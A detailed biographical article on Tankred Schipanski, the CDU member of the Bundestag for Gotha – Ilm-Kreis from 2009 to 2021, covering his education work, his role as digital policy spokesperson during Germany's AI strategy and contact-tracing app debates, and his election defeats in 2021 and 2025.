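# The career of Tankred Schipanski, CDU/CSU digital policy spokesperson in the Bundestag

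## Legal training, entry into parliament and work on education and research

Tankred Schipanski, born in Leipzig on 30 December 1976, is a German lawyer and politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). From 2009 to 2021 he sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, for the district of Gotha – Ilm-Kreis in the eastern state of Thuringia. He worked there on education and research, and from 2018 he was also the digital policy spokesperson of the CDU/CSU group, which the CDU forms with its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union. He held that role when the federal government adopted its first strategy for artificial intelligence in November 2018, at which time the group was the largest in the Bundestag.

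A policy spokesperson presents the parliamentary group's position on a single field in debates and to the press. The post is not a government office, so the spokesperson does not run a ministry and cannot commit the government to anything.

### Training and legal career

After military service with a Panzergrenadier brigade in Bad Salzungen, Schipanski studied law at the University of Bayreuth from 1996 to 2002. From 2005 to 2009 he was a research associate at the law institute of Technische Universität Ilmenau, according to IxTheo's library record *Schipanski, Tankred 1976-*. Many German lawyers use this junior academic post to write a doctorate. Schipanski apparently did not complete one, since official papers from 2009 and 2016 print "Dr." before other people's names but not before his.

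The record has a gap between Bayreuth and Ilmenau, from 2002 to 2005. Schipanski probably spent about two of those years in the practical traineeship that German lawyers complete between their two state examinations. A career chart from Universität Freiburg (2021) shows careers as a lawyer, judge or prosecutor following the second examination. The official list of election candidates in 2009 gave his occupation as research associate and *Rechtsanwalt*, the title of a lawyer admitted to the bar, so he had almost certainly passed that examination by then. Its date and place are not on record. It is also unclear how much he practised, since he had a university job in the years just before he entered parliament.

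He also came from a political family. His mother was the physicist Dagmar Schipanski (1943–2022). According to Academia Europaea's *Dagmar Schipanski*, she was rector at Ilmenau from 1995 to 1996, the CDU/CSU candidate for federal president in 1999, Thuringia's minister for science, research and the arts until 2004, and then president of the state parliament until 2009.

### Election in 2009

In Bundestag elections, each voter has two votes, as the Thüringer Landesamt für Statistik's *Bundestagswahl in Thüringen am 27. September 2009* (2009) explains. The first vote is for a candidate in one of 299 constituencies. In the elections from 2009 to 2021, the candidate with the most first votes won the seat, even without a majority. The second vote is for a party's state list, whose candidates fill the remaining seats. The Bundestag nominally had 598 seats, but 622 members were elected in 2009,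 according to a report in the Statistische Bibliothek, because parties could keep constituency seats beyond their proportional share.

Schipanski ran both in a district and on the party's state list, as did every CDU district candidate in Thuringia that year. He was seventh of fifteen on the list and one of eight candidates in Gotha – Ilm-Kreis. Three of his opponents there were sitting members of the Bundestag: Petra Heß of the Social Democrats (SPD), who held the seat, Cornelia Hirsch of the Left Party and Katrin Göring-Eckardt of the Greens.

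Schipanski won the constituency seat in 2009 with 29.1% of first votes to the SPD's 26.9%, so he did not need his place on the party list. The figures in the federal returning officer's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Bundestagswahl 2009* (final result) make it hard to credit him with a personal breakthrough. The CDU's share barely moved from the 29.0% it had taken in the district four years earlier, while the SPD's fell by more than ten points from 37.2%. In the three other Thuringian districts that passed from the SPD to the CDU that day, the CDU's share rose by 3.2 to 6.1 points. Schipanski took his seat on 27 October 2009 and kept it for three terms, until 26 October 2021.

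### The education committee and the hearing of December 2016

Schipanski sat on the Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment and the Digital Agenda committee. Much of the Bundestag's detailed work happens in committees, each of which covers one policy field and has members from all the parliamentary groups. They review bills and motions, question outside experts and recommend to the full house how to vote.

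Education is a difficult field for a federal politician because the states run the schools and most of the universities, and the constitution limits what the federal government may pay for. A public hearing on education, training and science in a digital world, held on 14 December 2016, shows this problem and the kind of contribution Schipanski made. The transcript, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 81. Sitzung* (2016), lists three papers for discussion: a motion by the Greens on preparing schools and universities for a digital society, a strategy from the federal education ministry, and a strategy adopted six days earlier by the states' education ministers.

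The largest item was a proposed "digital pact" for schools. The federal government would spend about €5 billion over five years on internet connections, wireless networks and devices for some 40,000 schools. In return, the states would commit to teaching plans, teacher training and common technical standards. In its written statement, Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, urged the states to accept the pact.

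Much of what the seven experts said was about why equipment alone would not be enough. Christoph Meinel, director of the Hasso Plattner Institute for software engineering in Potsdam, described schools that kept ageing computers in a separate room and employed nobody to maintain them. He wanted a "school cloud", in which specialists would run the software and store the teaching material centrally, so classrooms would need only screens and keyboards. Ulf Kerber of the Karlsruhe University of Education pointed out that the various strategies used "digital education" to mean quite different things, from teaching with media to computer science, and that nobody had measured what teachers could already do.

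Marlis Tepe, who chaired the education union GEW, wanted an end to the *Kooperationsverbot*, the constitutional rule that restricted federal funding of education, so that a school's equipment would not depend on its location. She compared pupils at a school that a wealthy businessman had equipped with pupils in Kiel-Gaarden, who had no such benefactor.

Universities also had a funding problem. Ernst Dieter Rossmann of the SPD calculated that €5 billion came to €125,000 per school and asked Horst Hippler, president of the German Rectors' Conference (HRK), for a comparable figure for higher education. Hippler had none and said nobody had dared to name one, because it would be very high and the funding would have to continue, since running and staff costs were three to four times the cost of the hardware.

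Schipanski spoke seventh of the eight members in the closing round and was the only one of them to raise copyright. He addressed everything to Hippler. The chair had remarked at the start that members very rarely put both their permitted questions to the same expert.

His subject was section 52a of the Copyright Act, which let universities put extracts from protected works online for their students in return for payment. The payments went to VG WORT, the society that collects royalties for authors and publishers of texts. The states had previously paid a lump sum, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled that universities must account for each use separately, which led to a new framework contract between VG WORT and the states' education ministers. Schipanski had heard that a working group that included the HRK was looking for a solution. He asked what the group was aiming for and what it was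 likely to achieve, particularly for digital course reserves, the collections of readings that lecturers put online for a class. He then asked whether a general exception to copyright for education and science in German law could have avoided the problem, and invited Hippler to stress how important such a rule would be.

Hippler replied that the rectors' conferences of all the states had rejected the contract because the administrative effort was far too great for the sums involved. The rate was 0.8 cents per page per student, and Germany had 2.8 million students. For example, a 20-page text for a seminar of 30 would cost €4.80, and somebody at the university would have to record the text, its page count and the number of readers to pay it. The working group, made up of the HRK, the state ministers and VG WORT, therefore wanted to keep lump-sum payment. Hippler thought publishers also wanted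 to know which works universities used, but that there were other ways to find out.

He agreed that the exception would be very helpful. He added that disciplines differ so much in how they use texts that it might be worth discussing separate exceptions for separate subjects. He did not say what outcome he expected from the negotiations or when he expected it.

This was a friendly question. Hippler had already called for a science exception in his opening statement, and had described itemised accounting as a return to the last century. Schipanski was giving him a second chance to make the case, and his phrasing suggests fairly strongly that he favoured the exception too, although he never quite said so. It was also a lawyer's question, about the legal conditions for digital teaching rather than the teaching itself. He left the digital pact and the *Kooperationsverbot* to others, so the hearing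 does not show where he stood on the federal role in schools. He was not leading for his group that morning, since its rapporteur on the subject was Sven Volmering.

The experts disagreed most sharply after Schipanski had spoken, again about universities. Hippler thought massive open online courses, which anyone can take over the internet, were no longer a real issue for German or American universities. Meinel disagreed. His institute had issued 350,000 course certificates in just under four years, and two thirds of the learners were over 35, people with jobs and families whom a conventional degree course would not reach.

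### Coalition talks, research boards and the Council of Europe

After the September 2017 election, Schipanski took part in the negotiations between the CDU, the CSU and the SPD that led to Angela Merkel's fourth government. He belonged to the working group on education policy, led by Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer for the CDU, Stefan Müller for the CSU and Hubertus Heil for the SPD. Such groups draft the chapters of a coalition agreement, which sets out a government's programme, but there is no record of which passages, if any, Schipanski was responsible for.

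He also held seats on the governing and advisory bodies of research and teaching institutions. From 2010 he was on the foundation board of caesar, the Center of Advanced European Studies and Research in Bonn, and he was a member of the senate of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's main organisation for applied research. While working on education policy in parliament, he also had ties to private higher education. He joined the supervisory board of SRH Hochschule Berlin, a private university, in 2014, and served as a trustee of the Association of Private Higher Education Institutions.

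Schipanski's last parliamentary role in the field was in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), to which national parliaments send some of their own members. The Council is separate from the European Union and concerned mainly with human rights and democracy. PACE's *Mr Tankred SCHIPANSKI*, his entry on the Assembly's website, records that he became a substitute member of the German delegation on 30 April 2020. He was the alternate for Elisabeth Motschmann on the Committee on Culture, Science, Education and Media, and from October 2020 also on its sub-committee for culture, diversity and heritage. His mandate ran until 23 January 2022, about three months after he had left the Bundestag.

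## Digital policy spokesperson from 2018: the AI inquiry, the AI strategy and the contact-tracing app

### The office and the committee

Schipanski took over as spokesperson in 2018 from Thomas Jarzombek, who had held the post since 2013 and had also chaired the CDU/CSU working group on digital policy. Jarzombek joined the government as coordinator for aerospace in April 2018, according to Ddorf-Aktuell's *Thomas Jarzombek wird Beauftragter für Digitale Wirtschaft und Start-ups*.

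The Digital Agenda committee, which the Bundestag had first set up in the previous term, had little formal power. Only the lead committee on a bill or paper makes the recommendation to the full house, and the others give opinions. The Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021) lists only four items on which this committee had the lead, none of them a bill: the government's digital strategy, the outline of its data strategy, the data strategy itself and the European Commission's data strategy. The committee formally took note of all four on 19 May 2021, more than two years after it had received the first.

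The committee's members could still ask questions. Bundestag committees may take up subjects within their field on their own initiative, and this one did so at almost every sitting, usually by hearing a report from the government. It questioned a Facebook representative about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of user data, and held public sessions on quantum computing, blockchain and Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency. Of its 85 sittings, 74 were closed to the public, which is probably one reason so few of Schipanski's statements on digital policy are available.

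The CDU/CSU had seven of the committee's 21 regular seats. Maik Beermann coordinated the group's work there, and Hansjörg Durz was the committee's deputy chair. Schipanski shared the AI brief with several colleagues. In *Fachgespräch Künstliche Intelligenz*, Steier describes himself as the group's rapporteur on AI, the member who follows the subject in detail for the others. Nadine Schön and Ronja Kemmer also worked on it. A CDU/CSU position on AI from these years is therefore weak evidence of what Schipanski himself thought.

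### The AI study commission and the speech of June 2018

Schipanski gave a speech on 28 June 2018, when the Bundestag set up its AI study commission. In such a commission, members of parliament and outside experts examine a broad subject as equals and write recommendations. The CDU/CSU and the SPD had agreed in May to propose one on AI, according to an announcement by the CSU's members of the Bundestag (CSU-Landesgruppe, 2018). The Free Democrats (FDP) and the Left Party had joined them as sponsors by the time of the debate.

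The commission was to have 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 experts, and about two years to do its work. It is unclear whether Schipanski was a member. Andreas Steier writes in *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse* that he himself was a member from September 2018. Schipanski told the Bundestag that he looked forward to the joint work, but he may have meant the work of the Digital Agenda committee, which he said would take the lead in following the commission for parliament.

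Schipanski was the ninth of fifteen speakers and the second of four from his group, according to the Bundestag's stenographic record. He began by correcting Marc Jongen of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing populist party. Jongen had just complained that nobody had asked his group to co-sponsor the motion, and had passed on a rumour that Merkel had forbidden it. Schipanski replied that the sponsors had asked every group and that he could not say why the AfD had declined.

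Schipanski then asked whether to believe the optimists, who predicted that machines would make daily life easier, or the sceptics, who warned that humans could fall behind. He did not choose between them. He thought that AI was still in its infancy compared with its potential, and that nobody yet knew where its development would lead. He expected this to change because the technology was advancing so fast. Speech recognition on phones, care robots and medical diagnosis were already in use, but he regarded them as first stages.

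Schipanski told Petra Sitte of the Left Party that the commission was therefore coming at the right time, not too late. Sitte had hardly disagreed. She had said that the term "artificial intelligence" was 60 years old, so one might think the Bundestag a little slow, but had then called the debate highly topical.

The dangers he named were mostly ethical. He did not want AI to degrade human beings, and he did not want an "Über-Ich", the German word for Freud's superego. He did not explain the term, but most likely he meant a machine authority that tells people what to do. He also thought Tesla head Elon Musk's urgent call for regulation should give politicians pause. For him, the commission's main question was which ethical limits the new partnership between human and machine needed.

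He wanted the state to provide guidance first and rules later. The commission should give an overview, analyse the subject and raise awareness, and parliament should then draw conclusions. He complained that the public debate ranged between "hype, hysteria and platitudes" and hoped the commission would avoid all three. In his view, politicians had to shape the social changes that AI would bring, not merely accompany them. This meant drawing economic benefit from the technology while setting an ethical and legal framework for its use.

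Schipanski argued that this concern with ethics set Germany apart from the United States and China, which people kept describing as the leaders based on technology alone. He left the technical side to Steier but defended German research, which he knew from his years on the education committee. He said the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) had worked on AI since 1988, alongside the Fraunhofer, Max Planck and Leibniz institutes, and that students could already study it at 20 universities.

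The government was about to produce its own AI strategy, so an inquiry that reported two years later might come too late to influence it. Schipanski saw no harm in the overlap, because the commission could use the results of both the strategy, due in the autumn, and a government digital summit in Nuremberg in December. When Anna Christmann of the Greens warned that the inquiry must not become a fig leaf for delay, he assured her that work on the AI projects in the coalition agreement would continue in parallel. He did not respond to her point that the planned Franco-German AI centre still had neither a concept nor a budget.

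He closed by asking members to distinguish themselves through creativity, self-confidence and emotions, human qualities from which machines were "currently" still far removed.

Schipanski proposed no law, no sum of money and no new authority, and he did not say where any of the ethical limits should lie. Most of the other speeches were just as general, which is normal at the launch of an inquiry, but a few were more specific. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD asked how much autonomy weapons should have and whether a human must always make the decision to use them. She also described software in Pennsylvania that predicted reoffending to help judges decide on early release, and said that skin colour weighed heavily in its predictions.

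Her SPD colleagues were more interested in distribution. Sören Bartol wanted society to share the wealth that machines produced. René Röspel expected autonomous driving to cost jobs and wondered whether a social market economy could distribute the gains fairly. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP worried that the state would regulate too early, and wanted lightly regulated test environments where researchers could try things out before legislators stepped in. Uwe Kamann of the AfD warned of state surveillance on the model of China's social credit system, but also wanted a programme to catch up with China and the United States economically.

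Sitte warned the CDU/CSU in particular that the European copyright reform then under negotiation would restrict text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Machine learning depends on this analysis. Schipanski did not take up her point, although he had asked about copyright exceptions for science at the hearing of December 2016.

The sharpest dispute was over how open the commission's work should be to the public. Christmann thought it wrong for a commission that was supposed to encourage public debate to meet behind closed doors. Her colleague Dieter Janecek cited France as an example, where more than 200 local events had accompanied the preparation of the national AI plan. A Green amendment failed, with support from only the Greens, the Left Party, the AfD and one FDP member. All the groups then voted to set up the commission.

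Mario Mieruch, who belonged to no parliamentary group, doubted that the new commission would make much difference. An earlier study commission, on the internet and digital society, had finished five years before, and its experts were still complaining that almost none of their proposals had led to political decisions. Sitte also feared that the new commission's results would go unused.

No statement by Schipanski on losing control of advanced AI systems has turned up, in this speech or elsewhere. His remark about an "Über-Ich" comes closest, but it is too short to show that he had that problem in mind. Two other speakers in the debate came closer to the subject. Röspel cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's fear that AI might be the worst thing to happen to humanity, and Durz, from Schipanski's own group, completed the quotation by adding that it could also be the best.

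### The AI strategy and its critics

The government presented its AI strategy on 15 November 2018. Schipanski had said it would do so that autumn. In the strategy, the government promised €3 billion by 2025, 100 new professorships and a larger network of research centres.

Three opposition parties, the AfD, the FDP and the Greens, soon tabled motions on the AI strategy. The education committee, rather than the Digital Agenda committee, had the lead on all three. Its report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019), appeared two days before the full house debated the strategy on 15 February 2019. The FDP wanted the government to focus the strategy on results. The Greens had also submitted written questions about the strategy's priorities and implementation, which the federal government answered on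 5 February (Bundesregierung, 2019). In the preamble, the Greens argued that policy should direct AI towards the common good and protect citizens' rights.

Industry mainly objected to the pace. Achim Berg, the president of Bitkom, pointed out on the day of the debate that the government had agreed the outline seven months earlier and the full strategy three months earlier, while global technology companies had pushed ahead. He thought filling even 20 of the 100 professorships that year would be an important step. Christmann had raised much the same worry in June 2018, and Berg's criticism makes Schipanski's reassurance to her look somewhat optimistic.

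Schipanski is not listed as a speaker in the February debate, and no comment by him on these criticisms has been found. As spokesperson for the largest governing group, he probably supported the strategy, but any claim about which parts he valued or whether he found it too slow would be a guess.

The AI study commission handed over its final report on 28 October 2020. In a statement from Bitkom (2020), Berg called it a reference work of lasting value. On 2 December, the cabinet updated the AI strategy and raised its funding from €3 billion to €5 billion, keeping 2025 as the end date, according to the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Weiterentwicklung der KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung*. But in Bitkom's response, Berg complained that the update set no clear priorities and that its many projects lacked the targets needed to judge later whether the strategy had worked. In April 2021, the Bundestag was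 still debating a motion that urged the government to put more emphasis on carrying out the strategy, according to a committee report from the Deutscher Bundestag.

In September 2023, the CDU/CSU group, by then in opposition, also criticised the AI strategy, arguing in a motion that it was five years old and no longer met current challenges. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024) summarises the motion. The group counted from 2018, disregarding the update that a CDU-led government had adopted in 2020. Schipanski had left the Bundestag two years before the motion, so it is not evidence of his own opinion.

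By 2026 Germany had its first separate digital ministry. KI Bundesverband (2025), an AI industry association, had welcomed its inclusion in the previous year's coalition agreement. Members of the Bundestag, such as Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues (2026) in *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, were debating how generative and agentic AI were changing business models.

### The contact-tracing app

Schipanski did take a public position on one concrete decision, the German government's choice of technology for a smartphone app to warn people who had been near someone infected with the coronavirus. The government was making this choice in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic.

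Such an app uses Bluetooth, a short-range radio technology. Each phone regularly sends out a code that changes over time and records the codes of phones nearby. The app roughly estimates distance from the signal strength and notes how long the contact lasted. It does not need the users' location. If a user later tests positive, the system warns those who were close enough for long enough, so that they can call a doctor, get a test or isolate.

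The dispute was about where the matching takes place. *Weitere Gedanken zum Contact Tracing mit "Corona Apps"* (Neumann, 2020) describes this as the main difference between the two designs. In a central system, an infected person's phone passes its record of encounters to a server, which works out whom to warn. In a decentralised system, the phone releases only the codes it has sent out. Every other phone downloads them, compares them with its own record and determines whether to alert its owner, so no authority receives a list of who met whom.

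A central server was more directly useful to health authorities, whose staff were already phoning people and knocking on doors to warn them. But whoever ran it would hold data on contacts across the whole population. In an open letter that week, about 300 scientists warned that central storage "would allow unprecedented surveillance of society at large".

The government first chose the central design, backing a system from PEPP-PT, a European consortium, with an app from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. Busvine and Rinke (2020), in *Germany at odds with Apple on smartphone coronavirus contact tracing*, reported this for Reuters on 23 April, the day after a government representative briefed the Digital Agenda committee. They quoted Schipanski in support of the choice. He said the solution required central storage of anonymised data but "represents a workable approach in terms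 of data ...".

The immediate obstacle was Apple, which did not let such apps monitor Bluetooth in the background and refused on privacy grounds to change this for a central system. iPhone owners would have had to keep their phones unlocked with the app open, which would have drained the battery. Apple and Google were instead preparing tools for decentralised apps. Anke Domscheit-Berg, a Left Party member of the committee, told Reuters that the chancellery was talking to Apple but that no solution was in sight.

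Schipanski's word "anonymised" was also open to challenge. In an open letter to the health minister, published on the website of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, the signatories noted that defenders of central storage relied on pseudonymising the data. This protects people less than anonymising, after which data no longer points to a person. Pseudonymous data has a code in place of the name, and someone with the right additional information can work out who it is. The signatories called the ministry's plans highly problematic for a free and democratic society.

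On 26 April, three days after the Reuters report, chancellery head Helge Braun and health minister Jens Spahn announced that Germany would change course and adopt a "strongly decentralised" design. A senior government source told Busvine and Rinke (2020), in *Germany flips on smartphone contact tracing, backs Apple and Google*, that there had been no alternative once Apple refused to give way. DW's *Germany U-turns on coronavirus app* (2020) put more weight on the pressure over privacy. PEPP-PT was already losing partners, who criticised its methods and its slowness to let outsiders examine its work.

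Two days later the government announced that the software company SAP and Deutsche Telekom would lead development of the new app. In a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag, members complained that the back and forth had squandered public trust.

If the government source was right, Apple's refusal forced the reversal, and ministers may not have come to share the scientists' view of central storage. The outcome did not settle the dispute over Schipanski's judgement on data protection. He was wrong to think the plan was workable, at least on iPhones, and the report that quoted him already described the problem. He was also defending what was then his own government's choice, so the quotation may show loyalty as much as conviction. There is no record of whether he later welcomed the decentralised design.

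## The constituency, the defeat of 2021 and his work since

### Gotha – Ilm-Kreis

Gotha – Ilm-Kreis lies in west-central Thuringia and includes the towns of Gotha, Arnstadt and Ilmenau, the university town where Schipanski worked before he entered parliament. About 241,000 people lived in the constituency in 2019. It dates from 1990 and passed from the CDU to the SPD in 1998, back to the CDU with Schipanski in 2009, and to the AfD in 2021. Schipanski held it for twelve years, longer than anyone else.

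Schipanski was the CDU's candidate in each of the last five elections. The shares below are of first votes.

| Election | Schipanski (CDU) | Main rival | CDU lead, in points | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 29.1% | Petra Heß (SPD), 26.9% | +2.2 | Schipanski |
| 2013 | 37.3% | Petra Heß (SPD), 25.0% | +12.3 | Schipanski |
| 2017 | 29.0% | Carsten Günther (AfD), 23.9% | +5.1 | Schipanski |
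| 2021 | 18.4% | Marcus Bühl (AfD), 26.5% | −8.1 | Bühl |
| 2025 | 20.0% | Marcus Bühl (AfD), 41.2% | −21.2 | Bühl |

The seat was only really safe in 2013, and that probably had more to do with his party than with him. The CDU took 38.2% of second votes in the district that year, slightly more than Schipanski's own share. His share had also been lower than his party's in 2009.

In 2017 the AfD replaced the SPD as his main rival, having risen from 5.8% to 23.9% in four years. Schipanski lost more than eight points and still won, because the SPD and the Left Party split another third of the vote. His 29.0% was almost the same share that had won him the seat in 2009.

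Four years later he lost more than a third of his remaining support and came third, 11,331 votes behind Bühl. Michael Müller of the SPD came second with 23.5%. Bühl won with 26.5%, a lower share than Schipanski had received in any of his three victories.

The seat changed hands in 2021 mainly because the CDU's vote collapsed. Schipanski received 16,303 fewer votes than in 2017, while Bühl received only 2,451 more than the AfD's candidate had that year. The SPD gained almost 6,000. These are net changes, so they don't show how individual voters switched. Some CDU voters may have gone to the AfD while earlier AfD voters went elsewhere or stayed at home.

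### Why he lost his place in parliament

Schipanski could still have returned to the Bundestag through the CDU's state list. But the number of seats a party wins in a state depends largely on its second votes, and its district winners fill those seats before its list candidates do.

In 2017 the Thuringian CDU won all eight districts in the state and no list seats. In 2021 it won three seats, according to an analysis of the provisional result by Hagn (2021) of the state statistics office. Manfred Grund won the only district the party kept, and Christian Hirte and Antje Tillmann entered from the list.

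Schipanski was probably on that list too, since seven of the CDU's eight district candidates were, but his position is not on record. If he was on it, he must have ranked below both Hirte and Tillmann.

Hirte also needed the list, because he lost the district he had held, Eisenach – Wartburgkreis – Unstrut-Hainich-Kreis, to the AfD on the same day. Bracklo and Kleensang (2021) introduce him in *Interview mit Christian Hirte* as the Thuringian CDU's lead candidate and, since September 2020, its state chairman. Seven sitting CDU members stood in Thuringia that year, and only three returned to the Bundestag.

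The winners in the table come from the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Elected candidates by Land lists (party resignations unconsidered)*, and the CDU's second-vote shares come from Hagn's analysis.

| District, 2021 | Winner's party and first-vote share | CDU second-vote share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eichsfeld – Nordhausen – Kyffhäuserkreis | CDU, 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Eisenach – Wartburgkreis – Unstrut-Hainich-Kreis | AfD, 24.8% | 18.3% |
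| Jena – Sömmerda – Weimarer Land I | SPD, 20.1% | 15.6% |
| Gotha – Ilm-Kreis | AfD, 26.5% | 15.5% |
| Erfurt – Weimar – Weimarer Land II | SPD, 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Gera – Greiz – Altenburger Land | AfD, 29.0% | 16.4% |
| Saalfeld-Rudolstadt – Saale-Holzland-Kreis – Saale-Orla-Kreis | AfD, 29.3% | 16.4% |
| Suhl – Schmalkalden-Meiningen – Hildburghausen – Sonneberg | SPD, 33.6% | 16.5% |

This was overwhelmingly a regional defeat. The CDU's share of first votes fell by 10.7 points to 20.9% across Thuringia, and Schipanski's fell by 10.6 points. He was 2.6 points below the party's state average in 2017 and 2.5 points below it in 2021.

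The pattern is much the same for second votes. *Kampf um das Kanzleramt* (2021), in the Bundestag's newspaper Das Parlament, put the national loss of the CDU and CSU at around nine points and called it catastrophic. The CDU lost 11.9 points in Thuringia and 12.3 in Gotha – Ilm-Kreis, so its loss in Schipanski's district was less than half a point larger than in the state as a whole.

Schipanski ran 2.9 points ahead of his party, slightly less than the four-point average for CDU district candidates in Thuringia. Some of his voters evidently gave their second vote to another party, but twelve years in the seat had not earned him an unusually large personal vote. Even with the average lead, he would have reached about 19.5%, still seven points behind Bühl.

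Schipanski's own reaction was about the AfD. On 1 October 2021, five days after the election, the regional news site Thüringen24 described him as stunned by the party and put his comparison in its headline: "Wie bei Trump!" ("Like with Trump!"). If he meant the way the AfD campaigned, his complaint may have been fair. But Bühl's vote was only 7% higher than his party's had been four years before, so the campaign can account for only a small part of Schipanski's defeat unless it also drove CDU voters to other parties or kept them at home. No fuller explanation from Schipanski or the local CDU has turned up.

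### His place in the party

Schipanski took his clearest stand in the CDU's internal disputes in October 2019. The party had just fallen to third place in Thuringia's state election, and two prominent conservatives, Friedrich Merz and former Hesse premier Roland Koch, were criticising its national leadership. Schipanski and 14 colleagues from the parliamentary group answered with an open letter calling on the party to rally around Chancellor Merkel and Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, who had beaten Merz in the contest for party chair the year before. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on 30 October that the signatories regarded the criticism from within the party as "extremely harmful".

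Schipanski knew Kramp-Karrenbauer from the coalition talks on education, which may have influenced him, though there is no evidence that it did. The letter is also weak evidence that he was a party liberal, because it appealed for unity and loyalty at a bad moment. In June 2017 he had voted against same-sex marriage, as did Merkel and most of the parliamentary group, so that vote does not set him apart from her either.

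The appeal had little lasting effect. Kramp-Karrenbauer announced her resignation as party leader in February 2020, and Merz took over in 2022. When Schipanski next stood for the Bundestag, in 2025, Merz was the CDU/CSU's candidate for chancellor. There is no record of whether Schipanski had changed his mind about Merz.

No dated record has been found of Schipanski holding a district or state party office. The best available measure of his standing in the Thuringian CDU is therefore his place on its candidate lists. He was seventh of fifteen in 2009 and fifth of sixteen in 2025, both middling positions. District candidates took all of the first seven places in 2025.

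### Consulting and the attempt to return

In 2022 Schipanski became a consultant in the Berlin office of the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte. *politik & kommunikation*, a trade magazine for politics and public affairs, reported on 5 December 2022 that he was joining the firm's government and public services business, which advises public bodies.

His experience with the education and digital committees would have been useful there, but the clients and projects he has worked on are not public. No statements by him on digital policy or AI have turned up from after he left parliament.

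It is also unclear how long he stayed at Deloitte. The Bundeswahlleiterin's *Lists for individual Länder of parties*, the official record of candidates for the 2025 election, gives his profession as lawyer, but he could still have been at Deloitte then, since consultancies also employ lawyers.

He stood again in Gotha – Ilm-Kreis on 23 February 2025, under a new electoral law. The law limits the Bundestag to 630 seats, and a district winner enters parliament only if the party's second votes cover the seat (Thüringer Landesamt für Statistik, 2025). A party can no longer gain extra seats by winning many districts, as it could when Schipanski was first elected. Winning the district would still have given him a seat, because the Thuringian CDU's second votes covered four. He would have taken one of them in place of the fourth candidate on the list.

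Bühl took 60,354 votes, more than twice Schipanski's total, according to the Landeswahlleiter Thüringen's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Bundestagswahl 2025 für den Freistaat Thüringen* (2025). The CDU won none of the eight Thuringian districts. The AfD won seven, and the Left Party's Bodo Ramelow won the eighth, in Erfurt and Weimar.

Compared with the rest of his party, though, Schipanski did fairly well. His share rose by 1.6 points while the CDU's statewide first-vote share fell by 0.3 points to 20.6%, nearly closing the gap between the two in earlier years. This may be partly because he was better known than most of the party's other candidates. Only one of the CDU's Thuringian candidates in 2025 was a sitting member of the Bundestag, compared with seven in 2021.

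His only remaining route to a seat was the party list, where he was fifth. All four of the CDU's seats went to the people above him: Hirte, Diana Herbstreuth, David Gregosz and Michael Hose. The parties that won seats in Thuringia received about 63,000 second votes for each of the state's 18 seats. At that rate, the CDU's 246,065 votes were worth slightly less than four seats, and the party probably needed tens of thousands more to win a fifth.

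When a member gives up a seat, the next candidate on the party's list usually moves up. Schipanski, in fifth place, was first in line behind the four Thuringian CDU members. The Bundeswahlleiterin's *Veränderungen im 21. Deutschen Bundestag* lists five replacements up to 1 September 2025, none of them for a Thuringian seat.
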